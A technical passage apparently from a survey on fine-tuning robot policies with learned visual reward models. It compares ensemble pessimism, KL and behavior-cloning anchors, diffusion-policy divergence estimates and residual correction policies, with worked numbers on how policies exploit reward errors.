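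Yang and colleagues also trained policies with and without the gate on two simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each version. Policies did worse without the gate because unreliable matches then earned reward. They also did worse when the gate was too strict because it withheld reward for real progress. In all the simulated experiments, the policy also received the simulator's success signal, so these experiments don't show how the gate performs when the policy receives only the learned reward.

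The experiments on physical robots are closer to that situation. Yang and colleagues kept the weights of a general-purpose base policy fixed and trained only the choice of random noise that the policy turns into movements. The table shows successes in 30 test attempts after 90 training episodes.

| Task | Before training | Yes-or-no success reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
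| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM did best on every task, and its lead on the last two is too large to be chance. But the gate may not be the reason, because RARM had a demonstration of the exact task while Robometer relied on its general training, and the robot experiments did not test RARM without the gate.

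The gate is probably better than Robometer's success score at detecting unfamiliar situations, because they will match nothing in the demonstration. It may also help when the robot acts on the wrong object, since the demonstration shows which drawer to open. But it cannot penalize damage, because RARM's tracked progress never goes down. A robot that places a cup correctly and then knocks it over keeps all the reward it has earned.

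### From the average to the minimum

The developer needs a rule for combining the ensemble's reward estimates. The usual options are the mean, the mean minus a multiple of the variance or standard deviation, and the minimum. Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. Their paper derives this for language models and does not test it experimentally, but the mathematics does not depend on what the reward models are scoring.

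Suppose that p is a distribution describing what the reward for an execution might be. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays a price for moving far from p. The effective reward is the worst result that the adversary can achieve:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }.

This is the KL-penalized training objective from earlier with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution is again an exponential tilt, this time toward low rewards. The worst distribution is proportional to p · exp(−r/β), and substituting it gives

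r̃ = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

As β grows, moving Q away from p is penalized more heavily, so Q approaches p and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces exactly to μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical execution that four reward models score at 0.8 and a fifth scores at 0.2. The last column uses the normal approximation, with the variance estimated from the five scores.

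| 1/β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .68 | .68 |
| 2 | .61 | .61 |
| 5 | .49 | .50 |
| 10 | .36 | .32 |
| 20 | .28 | −.04 |

The approximation is good for mild penalties but poor for strong ones. In the last row, it gives a reward lower than any model's score. Nothing in the data supports such a reward, and the full formula can never produce one.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves the developer one fewer setting to choose, though they acknowledge that the two could differ. With a shared β, the exponential tilt multiplies an execution's probability by exp(r̃/β), which is the harmonic mean of the multipliers that the individual reward models would have given it. A harmonic mean is dominated by its smallest value, so one model that gives an execution a low score can hold down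 its probability even when all the others score it highly. Using the average reward instead corresponds to the geometric mean, which a single low value reduces less.

The formula's most important assumption is that p describes real uncertainty about the reward. If the models are overconfident, p is narrow and there is hardly any penalty. Training can make overconfidence worse when preferences are recorded only as "A is better", because a 51% preference and a 99% preference then get the same label. The variance penalty also assumes that p is roughly normal, but the five scores in the example above clearly are not. An ensemble of five also gives a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the full formula relies on finer details of the distribution that are even harder to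 estimate.

Pessimism is also an assumption. A Bayesian average over the possible rewards is β ln E_p[exp(r/β)], which is above the mean, so uncertainty raises the reward because an execution that might be excellent is worth trying. The penalty makes sense only because training pushes the policy toward errors in the reward, which makes a high but uncertain score more likely than usual to be wrong.

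Developers should also check which measure of spread a method uses. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation, while the formula above subtracts the variance. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of .2 corresponds to a variance of only .04, so a λ tuned for one will be far too strong or too weak for the other.

### When every model makes the same mistake

No rule for combining scores can correct an error that all the models share. If every estimate is .9, the mean and minimum are both .9, and the formula gives .9 for any β. This is the main objection to ensembles, and the best evidence for it comes from Eisenstein and colleagues' work on language models.

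The ensembles did improve on single reward models. In one test, a language model wrote several summaries and the reward model chose the best. A larger reward model then judged whether the chosen summary was better than an ordinary one. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles with different pretraining also reached higher rewards for the same KL divergence, and their own scores were the least likely to rise while the larger model's score fell.

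The rule for combining scores made little difference. The plain mean usually did as well as any other option, and the minimum was generally worse. More cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on the summarization task. Any benefit came mainly from having diverse ensemble members, and penalizing their disagreement added little.

Eisenstein and colleagues then found several examples of exploitation that the ensembles had missed. A policy trained to give helpful answers began writing about half of them as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the individual reward models favored the same habit, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

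They suggest that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into that region. The same could happen with robots, and the three reward models that all missed the lid hitting the bowl may be an example.

Hahami and colleagues accept this limitation. They say the formula is only as informative as the distribution it starts from, and that a small or highly correlated ensemble provides a poor one. This would also explain why the minimum did badly in the language-model experiments, since it discards every score but the lowest. Some researchers send uncertain cases to a stronger judge instead of lowering their reward. A robot developer could similarly have a person watch the videos on which the models differ most. This avoids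 penalizing the policy for every unfamiliar movement, but the person would not be asked to review mistakes that all the models score highly.

### An illustration with the drawer task

The calculation below estimates what a two-model ensemble would do in the drawer task by combining Luo and colleagues' average Robometer and RoboReward-8B scores for the starting policy's attempts. It is only an illustration. Luo and colleagues did not train a policy this way, and they deliberately avoid pooling scores from different reward models because the scales differ.

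The population standard deviation of two scores, which divides by n rather than n − 1, is half the distance between them, so the mean minus one standard deviation equals the lower score. The figures for other failures can be calculated from the remaining averages and the share of each outcome.

| Starting policy's attempts | Robometer | RoboReward-8B | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
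|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | .64 | .95 | .80 | .16 | .64 |
| Wrong-object failures | .61 | .95 | .78 | .17 | .61 |
| Other failures | .18 | .72 | .45 | .27 | .18 |
| All attempts | .32 | .79 | .56 | .24 | .32 |

The penalty does not solve the problem. Wrong-object failures still score .61 after the penalty, far above the average attempt at .32, so the rule from the previous section predicts that they will become more common. The final column is identical to Robometer's scores because Robometer gives the lower average for every outcome, so adding RoboReward changes nothing.

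The penalty raises the scores of wrong-object failures relative to other attempts. They score about .22 above average with the plain mean and .29 above average with the penalty. The two models disagree most about ordinary failures, which Robometer scores very low and RoboReward scores fairly high, so those attempts receive the largest deduction. In the same exponential-tilt calculation, with 1/β = 5, the share of wrong-object failures rises from 14% to about 31% with the mean and to 34% with the penalty. The share of successes reaches about 40% with the mean and 47% with the penalty.

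Under weak optimization, a penalty stops a type of failure from growing only if

λ · (u_c − ū) > r̄_c − r̄,

where u_c is the average disagreement about that failure and ū is the average disagreement about all attempts. It is not enough for the models to disagree about wrong-object failures. They have to disagree about them more than they do about everything else. In the table, they disagree less, so the left side is negative for any positive λ and increasing the penalty can only make matters worse.

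Much of the disagreement in the table probably reflects the models' different scales. If each model's scores are rescaled so that other failures average 0 and successes average 1, wrong-object failures score about .93 on Robometer and 1.00 on RoboReward, while the average attempt scores about .3 on both. The models then disagree only slightly more about wrong-object failures than about other attempts, so λ would have to be above 20 to stop wrong-object failures from growing. The exact threshold depends heavily on rounding, but with a penalty that strong, minor differences between the models on individual attempts would outweigh the reward.

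Class averages can hide useful disagreement on individual attempts. RoboReward may have given low scores to some of the wrong-object failures that Robometer scored highest, in which case a penalty would help with those. The developer can check for this before training by scoring the starting policy's labeled attempts with every model in the ensemble and comparing how much the models disagree on each type of outcome.

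Luo and colleagues trained policies on a combination of Robometer and a second model, though the second model had learned from the true outcomes of 384 attempts, as labeled by the simulator. It was a small classifier that used the policy's camera features to recognize successful drawer openings. They multiplied its estimate by Robometer's score, so an execution needed high scores from both to earn a high reward. On the recorded attempts, the product separated successes from wrong-object failures with an AUROC of .828, compared with .372 for Robometer alone.

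They trained five policies on each reward, beginning from the second starting policy. Success rose from 23% to about 31% with Robometer and to about 39% with the product. The share of attempts that pulled the wrong drawer further open rose by 6.6 points with Robometer and by 2.1 points with the product, the latter within the margin of error. The second model was much smaller than RoboReward, but its training data included examples of this failure labeled as failures. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on a few hundred labeled attempts before paying for another large model trained on the same kind of data.

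### When the penalty is too strong

A policy has to try new behavior to improve, and reward models are most likely to disagree about new behavior. A strong penalty can therefore prevent the policy from learning a better way to do the task.

Suppose the average attempt scores .32 and the reward models differ by .05. The robot occasionally uses an unusual grasp that succeeds. The models give it .80 on average but differ by .25 because they have rarely seen it. Its reward is .48 above average, and its disagreement is .20 above average. With λ = 1, the grasp still scores .28 above average after the penalty, so the robot uses it more often. With λ = 3, it scores .12 below average, so the robot learns to avoid it. A wrong-object failure that scores .61 with the usual disagreement of .05 stays .29 above average at either λ, so the stronger penalty discourages the successful grasp but not the failure.

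A penalty at every step can cause another problem if it makes most rewards negative. The robot's total reward then falls the longer it works, so the best policy may be to end the episode early, if it can, or to stay in a familiar position where the reward models agree. Gates that hold progress at its previous value, such as RARM's, are less prone to this because an uncertain step earns zero reward instead of a negative one. But if a new movement never earns a reward, the policy still has little incentive to repeat it.

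RARM tolerates some departures from its demonstration. Yang and colleagues tested this on a set of longer simulated tasks by pushing the robot's arm out of position partway through. Policies trained with RARM succeeded 95.6% of the time without a push, 78.9% after a push of 10 cm and 48.2% after one of 20 cm. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded 48.8% of the time without a push and 23.7% after the largest push. The gate can evidently let the robot recover and rejoin the demonstrated path. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether it would reward a completely different way of doing the task.

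## Keeping the policy near demonstrations with behavior-cloning and KL terms

A disagreement penalty fails when all the reward models make the same mistake. An anchor penalizes departures from the demonstrations or the base policy regardless of how the reward models score them. This gives some protection against reward errors that nobody has found yet, but it also discourages useful departures. The amount of protection depends on easily overlooked details, such as the states in which the training algorithm compares the trained policy with the base policy.

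### What each objective holds fixed

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and D for the set of demonstrations. With a behavior-cloning loss as the anchor, training maximizes

E_π[Σ r_t] + α · E_{(s,a)∼D}[ln π(a|s)],

where α sets the strength of the anchor. The second term is largest when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrators did in the situations they encountered. Elsewhere it has no direct effect.

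A KL penalty compares the policy with a frozen copy of the base policy π₀ instead:

E_π[Σ (r_t − β · KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π₀(·|s_t)))].

The KL penalty that produces the exponential tilt splits into one term per action. Each term compares the trained policy with the base policy at a state the trained policy visits, so the penalty remains active far from the demonstrations. However, it also preserves the base policy's faults, whereas a developer can remove bad demonstrations before computing a behavior-cloning loss.

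Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-ACT*, put the anchor inside the reward. Their base policy predicts a sequence of arm movements in one pass. During training, a frozen copy computes its own movements from the same camera images, and the reward becomes

r′_t = r_t − 2 · ‖a_θ(s_t) − a_base(s_t)‖²,

where a_θ and a_base are the movements of the trained and frozen policies. The algorithm maximizes the sum of future rewards, so the policy also learns to avoid situations in which it would have to depart from the base policy later. A penalty added to the loss at each sampled situation affects only the action taken there.

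This squared penalty is closely related to KL divergence. If both policies are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, the divergence is ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²). The squared penalty doesn't divide by the variance, so its weight isn't comparable to a KL weight. Pang and colleagues start one of their tasks with σ at about 0.004, where their weight of 2 corresponds to a KL weight of roughly 0.00007.

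The missing variance also changes where the policy can move. Suppose the reward rises by g for each unit of shift. Under the KL penalty, the best shift is gσ²/β, so the policy moves furthest where the base policy's actions vary most. Under a squared penalty of weight λ, the best shift is g/(2λ) everywhere, even during a grasp, when the demonstrators may have been very consistent.

PAC-ACT's second term penalizes the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update. It limits how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it moves in total. If an update shifts the mean of a Gaussian action by a tenth of its standard deviation, the divergence is 0.005 nats. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved 10 standard deviations, and the divergence from the starting policy is 50 nats.

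Developers also mix demonstrations into the replay data, the stored past attempts that some algorithms keep learning from. This helps early on, when the robot rarely succeeds by itself, but it doesn't constrain the policy because nothing in the objective penalizes departures from the demonstrations. If the learned reward scores a wrong-object failure above a demonstrated success, training moves toward the failure even with the demonstrations still in the data.

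| Method | What the policy is compared with | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior-cloning loss | Demonstrators' actions | Situations in the demonstrations |
| KL penalty | Base policy's action distribution | Situations the trained policy reaches |
| Squared penalty in the reward | Base policy's actions | Situations the trained policy reaches, now and later |
| KL between updates | Policy before the latest update | Situations in the latest round of attempts |
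| Demonstrations in replay data | Nothing | Nowhere |

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL(π‖π₀) averages over the trained policy's actions, while KL(π₀‖π) averages over the base policy's. The difference matters most for rare actions. The table gives both values, in nats, for changes in one behavior's share of attempts, with all other behaviors grouped as a single alternative.

| Change in the behavior's share | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
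|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0% | 0.01 | infinite |
| 1% to 20% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0% to 20% | infinite | 0.22 |

KL(π‖π₀) puts a prohibitively large penalty on new behavior but almost none on dropping a rare behavior, such as a second grasp that the demonstrators needed once in a hundred attempts, after the cup slipped. KL(π₀‖π) puts the prohibitive penalty on dropping the second grasp and only a small one on new behavior.

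Behavior cloning minimizes KL in the second direction, because the average of ln π over the demonstrations equals −KL(demonstrator‖π) plus a constant that training can't change. A policy can therefore spend a fifth of its attempts on something no demonstrator did, and its behavior-cloning loss rises by about 0.22 nats. A network's probabilities are rarely exactly zero, so in practice the infinite entries are large finite numbers.

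KL(π‖π₀) is the better direction for keeping out unfamiliar behavior that happens to score well. But in the middle row, a failure that already occurs under the base policy becomes 20 times as common while the KL divergence stays below half a nat in both directions.

For Gaussian policies with equal spread, the two directions give the same number. They differ when the spread changes, as the full formula for one action coordinate shows:

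KL = ½ · [(σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²)],

where μ and σ belong to the trained policy and μ₀ and σ₀ to the reference. Narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.1 costs 1.8 nats, but widening it from 0.1 to 1 costs 47. A KL penalty in this direction therefore allows the policy to become more predictable and strongly discourages it from becoming more random.

### Measuring the distance for a diffusion policy

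The Gaussian formula doesn't apply directly to a diffusion policy, because many sequences of intermediate values can lead from random noise to the same movement. The movement's probability is an integral over all these sequences that can't be computed exactly.

However, the probability of one complete sequence is easy to calculate. At each step k, the policy draws its next intermediate value from a Gaussian whose mean μ_θ depends on the current value x_k and the situation s, with variance σ_k². The probability of the sequence is the product of these Gaussians. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so if the trained and base policies use the same variances, the divergence between their sequences is

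KL = Σ_k E[‖μ_θ(x_k, s) − μ₀(x_k, s)‖² / (2σ_k²)].

The average is over the trained policy's sequences. To estimate it, the developer runs the trained policy, passes each intermediate value through the frozen network as well, and adds up the squared differences between the two networks' outputs. The average is never smaller than the divergence between the finished movements, because different sequences can end in the same movement.

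Dividing by σ_k² gives the last refinement steps, where the noise is smallest, a very large weight. If the two networks' means differ by 0.02, a step with σ_k = 0.1 adds 0.02 nats to the KL, while a step with σ_k = 0.01 adds 2 nats. Setting a minimum value for σ_k prevents tiny late adjustments from using up the whole KL budget.

Many robots run the sampler deterministically, adding no noise between steps, so σ_k is zero and the formula breaks down. The usual substitute is the squared difference between the finished movements when both policies start from the same noise. *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses this substitute to anchor a diffusion policy while fine-tuning its weights.

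*Drift-Based Policy Optimization* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with a policy that turns noise into a movement in a single step. The method adds Gaussian variation around the policy's output during training, so that exact probabilities can be computed when the starting noise is known. Its anchor is the squared difference between the trained and frozen networks' outputs from the same starting noise.

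Using the same noise matters because the anchor otherwise penalizes the policy for randomness. Pang and colleagues found this when they kept a random input that their original policy had used to vary its movements. The success rate averaged 83.1% over the last 20 evaluations, compared with 96.4% without that input. They attribute the drop to the deviation penalty, which kept applying to fluctuations unrelated to learning.

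Tharwat and colleagues' own method, like Yang and colleagues' robot experiments, keeps the policy frozen and trains only a small network, the steering module, to choose its starting noise. The module's output is Gaussian, so the formula from the previous section gives its exact divergence from ordinary noise. Because the movement is a fixed function of the noise, the steered movements can't diverge from the frozen policy's usual movements by more than that.

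An approximation from image generation also works with deterministic samplers. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add noise to a finished image and measure how well the trained and reference models predict the change that would recover the image. A smaller squared error from the trained model suggests that it gives the image a higher probability than the reference model does. The same calculation is possible for a robot's movements, but the evidence from images applies to robots only by analogy.

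### What a budget of 2 nats allows

Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps, and at each step the base policy draws a one-dimensional action from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the trained policy keeps that standard deviation but shifts the mean by 0.1 at every step, each step adds 0.1²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.5 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 50 nats over the attempt. No single action would look unusual, since the average action is only one standard deviation from the base policy's mean.

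A budget of 2 nats for the whole attempt limits the shift δ to 0.02 per step, a fifth of a standard deviation, since 100 × δ²/(2 × 0.1²) = 2 at that value. If the policy shifts seven coordinates equally, as it might with an arm that moves in three directions, rotates in three and opens its gripper, the limit falls to about 0.008 in each.

The policy doesn't have to spread the 2 nats of KL evenly across steps. It could use all of them on a single step and shift that action by 0.2, or two standard deviations. If the gripper closes at that step, the shift may determine which block it picks up.

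The budget looks looser still when the policy chooses between outcomes. If the base policy produces an outcome with probability p, making that outcome certain uses ln(1/p) nats. In the drawer task, the starting policy opens the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, so a policy could open the wrong drawer every time and still be within 2 nats of the starting policy (ln(1/0.141) = 1.96).

### Close actions and distant states

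Many robot policies output small displacements from the hand's current position, so small shifts accumulate. If the units in the example are centimeters, each action differs from the base policy's by 0.2 mm on average, but after 100 steps the hand is 2 cm from where the base policy would have taken it. The base policy's own random variation adds up to a standard deviation of only 1 cm, because independent errors partly cancel while a constant shift doesn't.

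This calculation assumes that the policy gets no visual feedback on the position of its hand. A policy with a camera would normally correct some of the error, but training against a flawed reward can also change how it makes these corrections. Small differences can have large effects during contact. A few millimeters may determine whether the gripper catches a handle, misses it or knocks over the cup beside it.

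The demonstrations don't cover what to do after the cup falls, so a behavior-cloning loss has no data there. A KL penalty still applies, but it compares the trained policy with a base policy whose response to a fallen cup may be close to arbitrary. In an unfamiliar position, Pang and colleagues' base policy pushed the simulated arm into the table with a force of 8,452.5 newtons, far above the safety limit of 60. Reinforcement learning reduced the highest force to 120.9 newtons, which they link to a penalty for excessive force. That penalty used a simulated force sensor, whereas a reward model that works from images would have to estimate force from the images alone.

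Tharwat and colleagues showed how much an anchor's effect depends on where it applies. They taught a robot eight new tasks in a row in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and used a KL penalty on the steering module to protect what it already knew. The versions in the table used the same penalty weight and differed only in the situations where they computed the penalty. The imagined attempts come from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, on four groups of older tasks that the base policy had learned before the experiment.

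| Where the KL penalty applies | Final success on the eight tasks | Change on the older tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 16.9% | −30.8 |
| Current task's images, paired with older instructions | 24.9% | −23.3 |
| First image of each older task | 36.4% | −20.9 |
| Stored full attempts at older tasks | 73.9% | +2.0 |
| Imagined full attempts at older tasks | 74.9% | +1.6 |

Matching the reference in the first image of a task did little to preserve the rest of the task. The penalty worked when it covered the situations the robot passes through while completing the task. Tharwat and colleagues measured forgetting, not exploitation, but the same limit applies to a behavior-cloning loss. If training leads the policy outside the demonstrations, a close match on the demonstrations is weak evidence of how it behaves there.

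The anchor was also less effective when training changed the whole policy network. In another simulated benchmark, CALVIN, fine-tuning the network on one task reduced average success across eight tasks by 43.9 points. Adding an anchor on imagined attempts at the other seven tasks reduced the drop to 12.7 points. Tharwat and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to the changed weights, which could still alter behavior in situations that the imagined attempts didn't include.

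### Anchoring against errors in a learned reward

The anchors in that experiment protected old skills. Tharwat and colleagues use a separate anchor against exploitation, taken from DiWA, a predecessor that three of them helped develop in 2025. DiWA fine-tunes a diffusion policy entirely inside a world model, so the robot doesn't have to move during training. The reward comes from a small classifier that predicts from the world model's internal state whether the task is done.

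A policy trained this way can exploit actions whose results the world model predicts wrongly, or situations that the classifier wrongly labels as success. The second problem is likely because the classifier is trained only on demonstrations. Its positive examples are moments after a demonstration has completed the task, and its negative examples are other moments from the demonstrations, so it learns little about mistakes that no demonstrator made.

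The new method keeps DiWA's world model and classifier but trains only the steering module. Its behavior-cloning term is

L = E‖f(s, μ(s)) − f(s, w₀)‖²,

where f(s, w) is the frozen policy's movement from starting noise w, μ(s) is the module's preferred noise, and w₀ is ordinary random noise. Averaging over w₀ splits this into the squared distance from the base policy's average movement and a constant. The anchor therefore pulls toward the average, which can be a poor choice. If the base policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average goes straight through it. The frozen policy reduces this risk because it still has to produce the movement, but a strong anchor could distort the choice between left and right.

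Tharwat and colleagues give this term a weight of 0.05 when training uses the classifier's reward inside the world model, and a weight of 0 when the robot learns in the simulated environment with the benchmark's own success signal. They argue that the environment's reward is real, so there is nothing to exploit. This is reasonable for a success signal that a simulator computes from the positions of objects, but not for a visual reward model that scores a real robot's camera images. The robot and the drawer are real there, but the reward is still learned, so the argument for the anchor still applies.

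Their sensitivity study compares weights of 0.005 and 0.05 on one task, turning off a lightbulb in CALVIN. The policy learned faster and reached a higher final success rate with the 0.05 weight. They write that a small weight can lead to shortcut learning, exploitation of the world model or reward hacking, and that a weight larger than theirs could keep the policy too close to the base policy.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that an anchor reduces exploitation, but it is limited. It covers one task and two weights, neither of them zero. It also reports success in the environment without the classifier's score for the same policies, so a policy that failed because it fooled the classifier cannot be distinguished from one that simply learned badly. Telling them apart would require plotting the classifier's success rate in imagination against the true success rate at each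 weight. Exploitation would appear as a gap that widens during training.

The method as a whole improved true outcomes. When trained on one task at a time in the world model, it raised average success on the eight CALVIN tasks from 63.7% to 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for DiWA. DiWA's published version trains a separate policy for each skill, so the 43.9-point loss on other tasks comes from a setting it wasn't designed for. On a physical Franka arm, the base policy succeeded in 50% to 55% of trials on three tasks, and training in imagination added 40, 20 and 30 points, with 20 trials behind each rate. These results show that a policy can learn useful behavior from a learned reward with the anchor on, but not how much the anchor contributed, because every steered policy in these comparisons had it.

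For the LIBERO tasks, Tharwat and colleagues first cloned one policy from real demonstrations and another from the world model's replays of the same demonstrations. On the new tasks, the first policy succeeded 74.9% of the time and the second 19.6%. They concluded that a policy trained in that world model would exploit its errors. Instead of relying on the anchor to compensate for such an inaccurate model, they moved training to the environment and used the world model only to protect old skills.

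*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) also proposes keeping the policy near its pretrained version to limit how much it exploits a world model's errors, but this is a concept paper with no experiments.

### Stable training with a trustworthy reward

The clearest ablation of an anchor comes from Gao and colleagues. They fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with and without the anchor on robot manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark and simulated walking and running tasks from the D4RL benchmark. With the anchor, the average score was 0.90 on RoboMimic and 4,096.0 on D4RL. Without it, the averages were 0.75 and 3,273.5.

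In both benchmarks the environment supplied the reward, so the anchor had no learned reward errors to guard against. It helped because reinforcement learning on a pretrained network is unstable. Early updates rely on noisy estimates of which actions were good, and a few bad updates can destroy skills that the policy then has to relearn. Keeping the network close to its starting point limits this damage. That is a good reason to use an anchor, but a higher success rate under a correct reward doesn't show whether the same anchor would prevent a policy trained with Robometer from opening the wrong drawer.

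PAC-ACT's main experiments also used a simulator reward. Success rose from 60% to 100% on a task where a probe traces the inner edge of a rubber ring, and from 51.2% to 98.2% on an assembly task. Pang and colleagues never tested the method without the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from that penalty.

One additional PAC-ACT experiment comes closer to testing for reward exploitation. In the ring task, where the probe has to touch four regions, the policy received a reward only for overall success, without the usual rewards for partial progress and gentle contact. With both PAC-ACT terms active, it reached 100% success and still followed the ring's contour.

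Pang and colleagues then switched off the term that limits the change between successive updates. The policy soon stopped following the contour and touched several boundaries directly, which still satisfied the success condition. Its success rate over its most recent attempts peaked at 88.5% and ended at 72.7%, but only 22.0% of all its training attempts succeeded. The success rate alone didn't reveal the change in behavior, which the researchers found by watching videos and plotting the probe's path.

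The penalty toward the base policy apparently stayed on during this test, so it didn't prevent the shortcut by itself. The term that did seem to prevent it has no fixed reference and lets the policy move any distance, as long as it moves slowly. Slower updates may have given the policy time to find the demonstrated route to success before it settled on another. This was one test on one task, though, and the policy might still have learned a shortcut that earned more reward than the demonstrated route, even with slower updates.

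### The cost of weak demonstrations

An anchor limits improvement most when the demonstrations are poor or few. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for simple decision problems with countable situations and actions. In these problems, a cloned policy gives zero probability to any action missing from the demonstrations in a situation they cover. In some of them, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that every policy limited to the cloned policy's actions, including any fine-tuned one, falls short of the demonstrator by more than ε.

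With ε = 0.01, the theorem covers only datasets of fewer than five demonstrations, but the mechanism behind it also matters for larger ones. Suppose the demonstrators use a second grasp in 2% of their attempts. A set of 48 demonstrations, the number in Luo and colleagues' stacking task, has a 38% chance of containing no example of it. The cloned policy may then almost never try a second grasp, and a penalty on KL(π‖π₀) strongly discourages learning one.

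The proposed remedy, posterior behavioral cloning, trains the base policy on a distribution that reflects uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do. Ordinary behavior cloning copies the frequencies in the data, even when the data contains only a few examples of a situation. As a simplified example, suppose there are five possible actions and the demonstrators took the same one all three times they met a situation. Ordinary cloning gives that action a probability of 100%. Updating a uniform prior on the three examples gives it (3 + 1)/(3 + 5), or 50%, and the other four actions 12.5% each. After 300 identical examples, its probability would be almost 99%.

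The policy explores where there are few demonstrations and stays close to the demonstrations where there are many. Wagenmaker and colleagues report that this made later reinforcement learning more efficient, in simulation and on real robots, without reducing the policy's initial performance. Their theory assumes accurate reward labels during fine-tuning. With a learned reward, a broader base policy also produces more unusual behaviors during training, some of which may mistakenly receive high scores.

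### Changing the strength during training

The simplest way to keep the anchor from limiting the policy is to weaken it over time. The developer starts with a strong behavior-cloning loss because the policy's early estimates of good actions are unreliable. After each round, the developer multiplies the loss's weight by a factor slightly below 1. A weight that shrinks by 5% per round falls to about a tenth of its initial value after 45 rounds. The policy keeps its skills through the unstable early phase and can later surpass the demonstrations.

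This schedule makes sense if the anchor is there for stability and the reward is accurate. With a learned reward, it has a serious drawback because it removes the anchor late in training, when the policy has had the most time to find the reward model's errors, and leaves only the reward to constrain the policy.

Zhu and colleagues instead tighten the anchor during training. Their image generator learns under a KL penalty to the original pretrained model, and the strength of the penalty depends on the reward, so the model can learn quickly at first but has less freedom to exploit flaws in the reward model later. Many related methods move the reference toward the current model, which can let the model drift a long way in small steps if the reference follows too closely. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep it fixed. They report less reward hacking, which they checked with image-quality measures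 not used in training. This evidence applies to robots only by analogy. The method also changed the training objective and the way it generated samples, so the adaptive penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

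## Learning a small correction on top of a frozen imitation policy

A KL or behavior-cloning term puts a price on leaving the base policy's behavior, and a high enough reward can outweigh it. A residual policy can set a hard limit instead. The robot executes the frozen base policy's action plus a scaled correction from a second, much smaller network:

a_t = a_base(s_t) + α · c_θ(s_t).

Here s_t is the robot's current camera images and joint sensor readings, a_base is the frozen policy's action, and c_θ is the learned correction, with every component between −1 and 1. The constant α sets the largest correction the robot can make, even when a larger one would earn more reward.

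Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Policy Decorator* that small corrections might be enough, because a slight adjustment can often bring the robot back when a cloned policy's errors carry it away from the demonstrations. A small network can learn the adjustment. The base policy can be of any type, since the training algorithm needs only its outputs.

### The training loop

Most recent methods follow roughly the same steps:

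1. The developer clones a base policy from demonstrations and freezes it.
2. The robot runs the base policy with a little random noise on its actions, which gives the algorithm some initial experience near the policy's usual behavior.
3. At each step of an attempt, the base policy proposes an action, the correction network outputs a correction, and the robot executes the sum.
4. The algorithm stores the situation, the actions, the reward and the next situation.
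5. A second network, the critic, learns from the stored steps to predict the total future reward of an action.
6. The algorithm adjusts the correction network toward corrections that the critic rates highly, and the loop returns to step 3.

The reward enters at step 5, where the critic learns to match

y = r + γ · min_i Q_i(s′, a′_base + a′_corr).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a′_corr is the scaled correction there, and Q_1, Q_2 and so on are several copies of the critic. Unlike the pessimism of a reward ensemble, taking the minimum protects only against errors in predicting future reward, because all the copies learn from the same r. If the reward model gives a wrong-object failure .9, every copy learns to assign that failure a high value.

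Developers disagree about what input to give the correction network. Yuan and colleagues found that it usually did better with the situation alone, while *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also gives it the base policy's action. The critic's input matters more. A diffusion policy can choose different actions in the same situation, so the correction alone doesn't determine what the robot did. In a simulated lifting task, *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) found that a critic given only the correction worked with a deterministic base policy but failed with a random one, while a critic given the sum of the base action and the correction worked with both.

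Methods also differ in how they restrict the size of the correction. Yuan and colleagues use a function that keeps it between −α and α. *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) penalizes its squared size, which favors small corrections but sets no limit by itself.

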